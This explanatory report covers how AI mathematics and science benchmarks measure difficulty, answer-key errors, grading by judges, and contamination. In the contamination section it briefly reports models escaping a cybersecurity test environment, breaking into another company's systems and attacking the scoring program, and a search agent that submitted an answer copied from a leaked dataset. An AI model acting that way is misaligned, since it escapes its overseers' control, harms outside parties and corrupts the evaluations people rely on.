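Bloom calls this proof surprisingly short and elegant, and thinks the proof of problem 571 is the most difficult of the five. Each proof counts for one point, so a score on open problems is a count of successes on tasks of very different and unknown difficulty.

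### When the Lean statement is not the question

Comparator guarantees that the model proved the Lean statement, but not that the statement matches the question Erdős asked. Small details can change the meaning. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a carelessly written statement that uses subtraction may be trivially true or false.

The original question may also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project in which a proof-searching agent attempted 353 Lean statements based on Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were clearly solved. Some of the other statements were variants, or one part of a longer question. Problem 741 depended on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. That share may not settle on one value as the numbers grow,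 so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the statement that best represented each problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. A language model wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI said at launch that errors might remain and that it was looking for more expert reviewers. The statements are public, so outsiders can find mistakes that would have stayed hidden in FrontierMath's private tiers.

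The Lean requirement also makes models look weaker at mathematics than they are. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model with a $300 budget could find such a proof and still score zero if it could not also formalize it in Lean.

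### First Proof: solved but unpublished

Human referees can mark proofs that would take too much work to write in Lean. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, asks researchers for problems from their own work that they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round with formal grading. The contributors' proofs were at most eight pages long. Contributors could discuss the problems with AI models only through a service that kept no data. Several leading models tried each candidate in advance, and the organisers kept only problems that none of them solved.

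Four AI systems then attempted the ten problems within 24 hours without human help. Three of them were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, draft and check its work. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised proofs, with two or three assigned to each. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost | Cost per pass |
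|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem because of errors on OpenAI's side, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have passed that one too. Momus also had technical trouble.

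Unlike an open problem, a First Proof problem is known to have a solution of limited length, so a system that fails has missed something a person found. Contributors can also report how long they took, but those times were a poor guide to which problems were hard for the systems. Two systems flawlessly solved a lattice theory problem that had taken its two contributors four to five months. No system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work.

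When a benchmark problem already has a solution, the organisers have to keep it off the internet until the test is over, but a model may still have read something very similar. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a variant of his own theorem on how short a paper Möbius band can be, reworded so that nobody could apply the published result directly. He had worked on the original, on and off, for about four years. Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting his published proof, and two of them reused his labels without citing his paper. Adapting a proof takes skill, but it is little evidence of whether the systems could have found the idea themselves.

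Referees can judge proofs that a program can't, but their verdicts are partly a matter of opinion. One problem asks for which probabilities *p* an inequality always holds. The contributors had proved it for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for other values, such as *p* = 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it fails for most values above 1/3. The referees passed this answer, although neither the contributors nor ProofCouncil had a complete one. Referees also have to grade each new system's proofs, whereas Comparator can check another Lean proof with almost no extra work.

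The third batch, in October 2026, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, now mainly using GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Costs dropped to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems. The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027. If they keep the same length limit, the problems may be too easy to measure further progress by the best systems.

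### What happens once someone solves a problem

Once an open problem is solved, it becomes less useful for later tests because its solution can leak. Within three months, by 29 October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These include five that GPT-6 Astra solved for Epoch AI, as well as problems solved outside the benchmark.

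Many of the outside solutions came out on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. The model had used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. The model fully solved about 63% of the 372, or around 6% of all those it tried. That is close to GPT-6 Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, but the problems, budgets and rules of proof were all different.

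Epoch AI's remedy is to drop every problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This was not yet necessary in October, when the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested was June 2026. For a model with a November cutoff, the remedy would leave at most 51 problems.

The smaller test is less precise. A model with a 3% chance on each problem has about a one in eight chance of scoring zero on 68 problems, and about one in five on 51. Which problems the filter removes matters more than how many, because it removes exactly those that people or models have solved. It would remove both problems that GPT-6 Astra officially solved, so the model's score would fall from 3% to 0%. Every older model would score zero on the remaining problems unless it had solved one after the new model's cutoff. Solving two of the remaining 51 would therefore be a greater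 achievement than solving two of the original 68, although the scores of 4% and 3% look almost the same.

The filter also misses some contamination. It removes a solved problem but not related ones, so a published proof about one Sidon problem could help a later model with the other six. It relies on the date a solution became public, but a developer whose internal model has solved a problem could train its next model on the proof before publishing it. Epoch AI points out that failures remain informative even without a filter. If a new model can't solve a problem that an older one solved, the new model is probably weaker at mathematics, whatever its training data contained.

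## How the difficulty of the questions is measured

If a benchmark has an answer key, its builders can measure difficulty in ways that are impossible for unsolved problems. GPQA's team compared experts' answers with those of people outside the field, MathArena's team used the results of human contestants, and Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' ratings for FrontierMath. Other teams kept only the questions that current models got wrong. These measures often give different results because each depends on who tried the questions and under what conditions.

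### Measuring difficulty with people

Expert accuracy, the share of specialists' answers that match the answer key, is the most direct measure of difficulty, but low accuracy can result from hard questions, faulty questions or careless experts, as Rein's team found with GPQA. The figure also depends on how many people attempt each question. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected new mathematics questions from mathematicians and gave 79 of them to 25 people in five teams, ranging from olympiad contestants to PhD-level researchers. Together the teams solved 40 of the 79, counting a question as solved if any team solved it, so a typical team must have solved fewer.

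The gap in accuracy between experts and non-experts measures how much a question depends on specialist training. A large gap suits the oversight experiments that GPQA was built for, but it is a poor guide to how hard a question is for language models, because they are trained on textbooks across many fields.

A contest percentile is a contestant's rank among everyone who took the exam, so it adjusts for how hard the exam was. OpenAI's o3-mini scored much lower on the HMMT than on the AIME but was just ahead of the top 1% of contestants on both. Contestants work by hand under a time limit, though, so their rank partly reflects speed, and someone who would solve every problem in a week can still rank low.

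Authors' estimates of solving time are easy to collect but hard to check, since each describes one person with one background. The times that First Proof's contributors reported poorly predicted which problems the AI systems could solve. The time needed to write a question is easier to record. SOOHAK's contributors said that a question for its hardest part often took a day or more to write. In 2025, one of them could draw a hard question from a single specialised paper, but as models got better at searching, hard questions increasingly had to combine several papers.

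Questions that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. In ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people get nearly all of these puzzles right but do no better than chance on questions like GPQA's. Many language models have done well on such questions and poorly on the puzzles.

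### Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measured a question's difficulty by whether leading models failed to answer it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists in many subjects submitted questions, which the organisers immediately tried on several models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human review cut them to 2,500. Reviewers did not have to check an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

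All the models in the first release scored below 10%, in large part because the organisers had removed the questions that such models could answer.

The filter also collects errors. A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes, since a model that solves it correctly gets marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and the models solve 70% of the sound ones. All of the 5% survive. Of the 95% that are sound, only 30% survive, which is 28.5% of all submissions. The share of wrong keys in the surviving set is

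0.05 / (0.05 + 0.285) = 15%.

In general, if a share *e* of submissions have a wrong key and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the surviving set has a share *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)) of wrong keys. The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Sound questions that the models solve | Wrong keys among submissions | Wrong keys in the surviving set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
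| 70% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 5% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% | 51% |

In Humanity's Last Exam, the filter let through about 19% of attempts (13,000 of 70,000). If 3% of attempts had wrong answer keys and all of them passed the filter, they would have made up 16% of the questions sent to the reviewers. This estimate is rough because writers could revise and resubmit a question, and each try counted as an attempt. Resubmission may also have increased the share of flawed questions, since a writer who keeps changing a question until every model fails may stop at a version with a mistake in it.

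### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

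Phan and colleagues responded with checks of their own and added the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those subjects rose to 25% if a single reviewer decided. The audits differ partly because a published paper can contradict an answer that an expert would accept, and because one reviewer will object to more answers than a panel will. But even 18% is far too high for a test on which the best models scored below 10% when it came out.

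Physics has had the most thorough audit. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. The model failed 98 of them on every attempt. Physicists reviewed those 98 and attributed 86 of the failures to a faulty question or answer key, four to the marking and eight to the model.

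This is what the formula predicts for a strong model. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 90% of the 116 questions that the physicists did not find faulty, failing only 12, and nearly all the questions it had failed were faulty.

One of the wrong answer keys is for a question about four stars. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the apparent angle between two stars, and the official answer is −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the fraction cannot be negative. The question writer had the right expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, and the answer should be 2 − √2.

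The table gives average scores over four attempts, before and after Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 faulty questions. These scores are from September 2026 and cover only physics.

| Model | All 202 questions | Remaining 116 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% |

The scores in the right-hand column are probably too high. The physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so any faulty question that it happened to get "right" stayed in. Removing 86 questions on which it scored zero would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to 82%, so the size of the rise mainly reflects how many questions the reviewers judged faulty. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and gave different verdicts on 24. In 13 of those cases, they disagreed about whether the question or the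 model was at fault. A third reviewer settled the disagreements.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a separate check of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which (16%) had a wrong or physically impossible official answer. The rate in the Yale audit was much higher, at 43% (86 of 202), but that audit also counted ambiguous questions. The answer to one such question, about metal fatigue, depends on the maximum number of load cycles considered. The official answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. The true share of defective physics questions probably lies between the two figures.

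Some of the models' genuine mistakes are odd. One question asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that correct for double counting in particle physics. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. Experts would have misjudged what made this question difficult, because anyone able to find the factors could easily add them.

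An independent expert can remove most of the errors that the filter collects. In the example with 5% wrong keys, suppose the builders also require a second specialist, working without the key, to reach the keyed answer. If specialists do so on 65% of the sound questions and 5% of the faulty ones, wrong keys fall from 15% of the set to just over 1%. The check also removes about a third of the good questions, probably the hardest ones. GPQA accepted that loss, and Humanity's Last Exam mostly did not.

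### Bias against the models that did the filtering

Choosing questions that a model got wrong also biases the set against that model, as happened with LiveMathBench's hard split and the two models used to select it. SOOHAK provides a rough check on the size of this bias. A question submitted through its main system entered the hardest part only if a panel of open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, failed to solve it. On the finished set of 340 questions, those two scored 11.3% and 8.0%. Kimi 2.5 and GLM-5, two open models not in the panel, scored 13.9% and 9.6%, so the bias looks small. The panel's models scored above zero because their answers vary between attempts and because Son and colleagues bought some of the questions separately.

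Paying writers for questions that models fail may encourage faulty questions. Son and colleagues assigned each accepted question to a part of the benchmark based on models' failures, and paid between $36 and $3,623 for it depending on the part. As a safeguard, two reviewers compared the models' solutions with the writers' and followed up on disagreements, which led to 87 corrections.

Ninety-nine of the rejected questions are used to test whether models notice flaws. These questions contradict themselves, lack a necessary assumption or have no unique answer, and a model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. GLM-5 scored highest, at 49.5%, and Qwen3-235B scored 2.7%. A model that confidently answers impossible questions will also do so when a benchmark includes them by mistake, and nobody may notice.

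### How the answer format changes difficulty

The same mathematics can be easy or hard depending on the form of the answer. LiveMathematicianBench, a live benchmark, turns theorems from new research papers into multiple-choice questions that usually ask for the strongest true conclusion. Each question has one correct option, one that is true but weaker, and three false ones, according to the project's website (LiveMathematicianBench, 2026).

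A simple question of this type would be "If a whole number is divisible by both 4 and 6, what is the strongest conclusion about it?" The options might be that the number is divisible by 12, 6, 8, 9 or 24. The correct answer is 12. A solver can find it without a derivation, because testing the options on a few examples, such as 12 and 36, rules out 8, 9 and 24, and divisibility by 6 is true but obviously weaker.

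*LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) blocks this shortcut for about half of its questions. It replaces the correct option with a statement that one of the remaining options is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. In the example, this statement would replace "divisible by 12", and the solver would have to work out that "divisible by 6" is true but not the strongest possible conclusion, without being shown the stronger one.

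| Model | Ordinary options | Correct option replaced | All 177 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 17.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.2% | 30.6% | 41.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 92 ordinary questions and 85 altered ones. Gemini is 15 points ahead on the ordinary questions and 13 points behind on the altered ones, so which model looks better depends on the question format.

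He and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models rely heavily on testing the options. Gemini's 17.6% fits that explanation, since it is below the 20% expected from random guessing. A solver who only looked for a true option would choose the weaker statement every time and score zero. But the altered questions add a task as well as removing a shortcut, because the solver must now judge whether a better theorem exists. The two groups also contain different theorems, so some of the gap could come from the mathematics. The pipeline also kept questions that a leading model had failed, which raises the risk of faulty answer keys, although people reviewed all 177 questions.

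Epoch AI gives credit on GPQA Diamond only when a model writes its answer as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. Three older, smaller models scored between 13% and 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often ignored this instruction. Their scores partly measure whether they can follow a formatting rule.

### When the judge makes questions look hard

When a question has no answer options, a person or program must decide whether a model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this decision matters on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician checked every problem, edited 647, and set aside 247 that asked for a proof or an estimate, depended on an image or were unusable. The cleaned set, Omni-MATH-2, has 4,181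 problems with exact answers. Five models answered them. Omni-Judge, a small model trained to mark this benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then marked the same answers.

The ranking changed with the judge, and Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini graded the answers. The table shows the score Omni-Judge gave minus the score GPT-5 mini gave, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest quarter of problems | Hardest quarter |
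|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | +3.9 |

On the hardest quarter of the problems, changing the judge shifts Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14 points relative to GPT-5's. A researcher who used Omni-Judge would conclude that Gemini performs much worse on these problems than it does.

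Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. They set aside 14 because the problem or its key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong on 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one problem the official answer is the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*, and GPT-5 gave *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are always equal (both are 4 for *n* = 3), but it takes some mathematics to show this, and Omni-Judge rejected the answer. The check covered only GPT-5's answers, and only those on which the judges disagreed, so it would miss any mistakes the judges share.

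Rule-based markers can be worse. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, marks an answer by comparing its written form with the key's. In one problem it gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 56 PHYBench questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed and attributed 40 to this kind of marking error. On a sample from another set, PRISM-Physics, the model's score rose from 13.0% to 94.6% after they changed the marking and dropped the faulty questions. Taken as a measure of difficulty, the 13% would have made these problems look about as hard as research.

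CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, may be a third case. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on all 70 challenges in Artificial Analysis' test. The official answers are secret, so Ansari and colleagues had specialists solve 56 of the challenges independently and marked the model against those solutions. It scored 82.6% with the original wording. Leaving out 14 challenges can't explain a gap of 50 points, so most of it must come from the marking or from wrong official answers. Anthropic separately corrected 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

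### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Item response theory, which MathArena uses to estimate its expected performance figure, avoids having to choose a group of people or a panel of models in advance, because it infers difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest version leaves out MathArena's discrimination parameter, so that each question has only a difficulty:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

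*P* is the chance that the model answers correctly, which reaches 95% when ability is about three units above difficulty.

The formula also gives a question's information, the statistical measure of how much an answer helps in estimating a model's ability. In the one-parameter version, this is *P*(1 − *P*). A question that a model gets right half the time has an information of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that it gets right 95% of the time has 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth as much. A right answer to a very easy question hardly changes the estimate of ability because it was expected, and surprising wrong answers are rare.

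The standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. On a test of 198 equally difficult questions, the same number as in GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 0.14 units for a model that scores 50% and 0.33 for one that scores 95%. Measuring the second model as precisely as the first would take about 1,040 such questions.

The standard error of the score itself gets smaller near 100%, but each point there stands for more ability. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 more units of ability, while going from 95% to 99% takes 1.65 more. On a saturated test, a gap of two or three questions could therefore reflect a large difference in ability or none at all.

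Wrong answer keys do the most damage here. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves every question with a correct key scores 95%, and the formula places it 2.9 units above the difficulty of the test. A model that solves 97% of those questions scores 92% and is placed 2.5 units above. Any better model is placed between 2.5 and 2.9 units above, however much better it is.

### One scale for many benchmarks

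The same mathematics can link tests that share no questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this to put models from several years on one scale, although Epoch AI notes that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index has 41 component benchmarks, and Google DeepMind funded the paper.

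The index treats each benchmark as if it were one long question. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses the same kind of formula as MathArena, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (MathArena's discrimination). The benchmarks can be compared because many models have taken several of them. If the same models score lower on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder, and a new model's result on the harder benchmark counts for more. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two.

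The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual data, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

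ARC-AGI clearly separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it soon stops distinguishing between stronger models. WeirdML separates models less precisely but continues to do so over a wider range of ability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range give little information about the model's ability.

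A single scale makes sense only if models that are good at one test tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. These correlations are high enough for a single index to be a useful summary, but a model can still be much better at some things than its index value suggests. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low value, and that a model trained towards particular benchmarks may get one that is too high.

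The scale does not work for people. By the formula, someone who solves 95% of the ARC-AGI puzzles has a capability of about 159, well above GPT-5's. But most of those people would do no better than chance on GPQA, where GPT-5 scores far higher.

Any fault in the tests that the index combines also affects the index. A benchmark looks easier than it is if many models have memorised its answers. Errors in the answer key make it look harder, as happened with FrontierMath before Epoch AI corrected it.

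## Live and static benchmarks compared

The benchmarks in the previous sections differ mainly in where their questions come from, who can read them and how long they stay in use. The table shows five of them as they stood in autumn 2026.

| | GPQA Diamond | LiveMathBench | ArXivMath (MathArena) | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Specialists wrote them | Exams and contests | New research papers | Mathematicians wrote them | Unsolved problems |
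| Public or private | Public | Public | Public | 12 public, 326 private | Public |
| Refresh rate | Never | Two editions, none since mid-2025 | Monthly, each edition retired after three months | Never, apart from corrections | Never, but solved problems drop out |
| Size | 198 | 119 and 100 | About 50 per edition | 338 | 68 |
| Human baseline | 69.7% (new panel, probable) or 81.3% (question checkers) | None | None | Mathematicians' ratings only | Nobody had solved any |
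| Known errors | About 3.6% of keys suspect | A few suspected in the mock exams | Reviewers drop faulty questions before and after testing | 42% of the original set, since corrected or removed | None reported, though some Lean statements may be wrong |
| Best score | 96.3%, saturated | 88% and 69% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 90.4% in October | 97.6% on Tier 4, saturated | 3% |

The row for known errors partly reflects how thoroughly each benchmark has been checked. Epoch AI had models and mathematicians search all of FrontierMath for errors, and the other four have had lighter checks.

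Refreshing the questions has not prevented saturation. ArXivMath gets new questions every month, and its leading model still scores above 90%. The benchmark furthest from saturation is a fixed list of unsolved problems. Refreshing a benchmark is therefore mainly useful for protecting it from leaks, and it protects against only some of them.

### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination by what information reaches the model.

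| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question or its answer, in any wording | Keep the questions out of training data |
| Derivative | The document that the question came from | Check the sources, or write questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The later event or discovery that settled the question | Ask about things still unsettled at the training cutoff |
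| Distributional | Many other questions with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Cut off outside access and read the transcripts |

Each type of contamination can survive the remedy for the one before it. For example, a test might ask which gene causes a patient's disease. Secret questions stay out of the training data, but the model may have read the published case reports behind them. If the test uses only evidence from before the gene's discovery, a model trained after the discovery may still remember the gene. Newer discoveries would fix that, but the questions may still follow a pattern that the model has practised thousands of times. Even a test with an unfamiliar pattern fails if the model can look up the answer while taking it. A private set prevents only the first of these five problems.

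None of the benchmarks in the first table prevents all five types of contamination. Keeping FrontierMath's problems secret prevents direct contamination, except through OpenAI, which has most of them. ArXivMath uses recent papers, which prevents direct and temporal contamination in models with earlier training cutoffs, and MathArena turns off internet access to prevent acquired contamination. Both benchmarks are still vulnerable to distributional contamination, because developers can train on any number of similar questions.

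Acquired contamination can also happen without the web. A programming task may come with a version history that already contains the correct solution. In the extreme case, the model breaks out of its test environment. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI first said they had reached the answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they had been attacking the scoring program. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for the test. One incident can't show how common such escapes are, but it does show that the owner of a private set can no longer assume that cutting off the network will keep a capable model away from the answers.

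Since acquired contamination depends on a particular run, a benchmark's owner can't certify in advance that future scores will be free of it. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to report the controls against each type of contamination, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. To check how much evaluators disclose now, they had two people from outside the design team rate one evaluation in each of 41 documents, including system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports, on eight items. Of the 38 documents kept in the study, 13% fully described the testing budget, such as the number of attempts and the software around the model. Only 5% fully described controls against direct contamination, and no document covered all five types.

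The two readers often disagreed. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Across the eight items, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one reader rated five documents a second time, kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.84.

Some of the low kappa values are misleading. For derivative contamination, kappa was zero even though the readers gave the same rating to 79% of the documents, because they rated nearly every document "absent" and would agree that often by chance. The disagreement over acquired contamination is more serious. Even after the readers received further guidance, 18 disagreements remained, ten of them about whether the item applied to the evaluation. The percentages are therefore rough, but they don't need to be exact to support the conclusion that disclosure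 is poor. Even counting partial mentions, only 21% of documents addressed direct contamination.

### Answers found by web search

Web search is the best-documented form of acquired contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They logged every page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face. Hugging Face lets owners restrict access to a dataset, but any user with access can upload another copy.

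The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In one transcript, the agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in a copy that a stranger had uploaded, and submitted the copied answer. Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on these questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate.

The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the team blocked Hugging Face and reran them, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Because these questions make up only 3.4% of the exam, access to Hugging Face added about half a point to the total score. The agents could still find answers elsewhere. When the team limited searches to pages from before the exam's release, scores fell, especially for Sonar Deep Research. Some of that drop may come from losing useful newer pages unrelated to the exam.

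Search affected GPQA scores less. The agents retrieved a copy in 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts, but those attempts were no more accurate than the others. Scores barely changed even when the team switched search off. These results fit the aim of Rein's team, which was to write questions that a search engine would not help answer.

A test's exposure can grow with age. Wang and colleagues found that an agent opened a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, a medical test from 2022, but for only 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) from MedXpertQA, a medical test from 2025. Exam-preparation sites also often copy sets like MedMCQA, so age isn't the only difference.

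The same experiment shows that evaluators can't treat every gain from search as cheating. Web access raised the agent's score by 15 points on MedMCQA and by 12 on MedXpertQA. MedXpertQA is newer and few of its answers had leaked, so nearly all of its 12-point gain must have come from legitimate research.

NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent can find solutions during a test even when the questions are newer than the model. MathArena tests models offline to prevent this.

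### Comparing scores from different editions

The main drawback of changing the questions is that scores from different editions are not directly comparable. Suppose model A scored 60% on edition 1 of a live benchmark, and model B, released later, scored 66% on edition 2. To compare them, an evaluator needs to know how much the editions differ in difficulty. If the same group of older models averaged 50% on edition 1 and 44% on edition 2, then edition 2 was six points harder. B would have scored about 72% on edition 1, so its lead over A is about 12 points.

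Leaks can distort this calculation. If seeing some of edition 1 in training had raised the older models' scores on it by four points, their true average would be 46%. Edition 2 would then be only two points harder, and B's lead would be 8 points, provided that A had not seen the questions. If A had also gained four points, its true score would be 56%, B's equivalent score would be 68%, and the lead would again be 12. The calculation therefore overstates the newer model's lead when a leak raises the older models' scores more than A's.

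An evaluator can avoid this by linking the editions through models that finished training before edition 1 came out. However, such models may be much weaker than the ones being compared, and are therefore often the least informative links. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a test whose difficulty scale comes from a panel of reference models, and warns that its fixed questions may measure a new model's ability poorly if that ability is outside the panel's range.

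Adding points also fails near the top of the scale, where it would convert a score of 97% on edition 2 to 103% on edition 1. Item response theory avoids this by measuring difficulty on a logistic scale, where the fall from 50% to 44% is 0.24 units. Adding 0.24 units to B's result gives 71% instead of 72%, and adding them to 97% gives 97.6%.

Even this assumes that the new edition shifts every model by the same amount. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) tested that assumption on Time Horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Seven systems had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. If one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6), so the revision had probably widened the differences between systems. The paper recommends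 choosing the shared systems or questions in advance, so that they cover the whole range of scores and several model families.

The link also has its own error. Suppose each edition has 50 questions and four older models took both. If all the errors were independent, the standard error of B's 12-point lead would be about 11 points. Using a hundred older models would reduce it only to just under 10, because A and B each answered only 50 questions. The real error is somewhat smaller, since models tend to miss the same questions and the link cancels the error they share. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) repeats the link for many plausible estimates of the questions' difficulty, so the link's uncertainty carries over into the final comparison.

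The simplest solution is to run model A on edition 2. MathArena pays $11.49 per problem for Gemini 4 Argon, and at that price 50 questions would cost about $575. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that language models are well suited to linking because every model can answer every question, which is rarely practical with people. But MathArena stops running old models to save money, and developers withdraw them. The evaluator also needs the same version of A, since a developer may update a model without changing its name.

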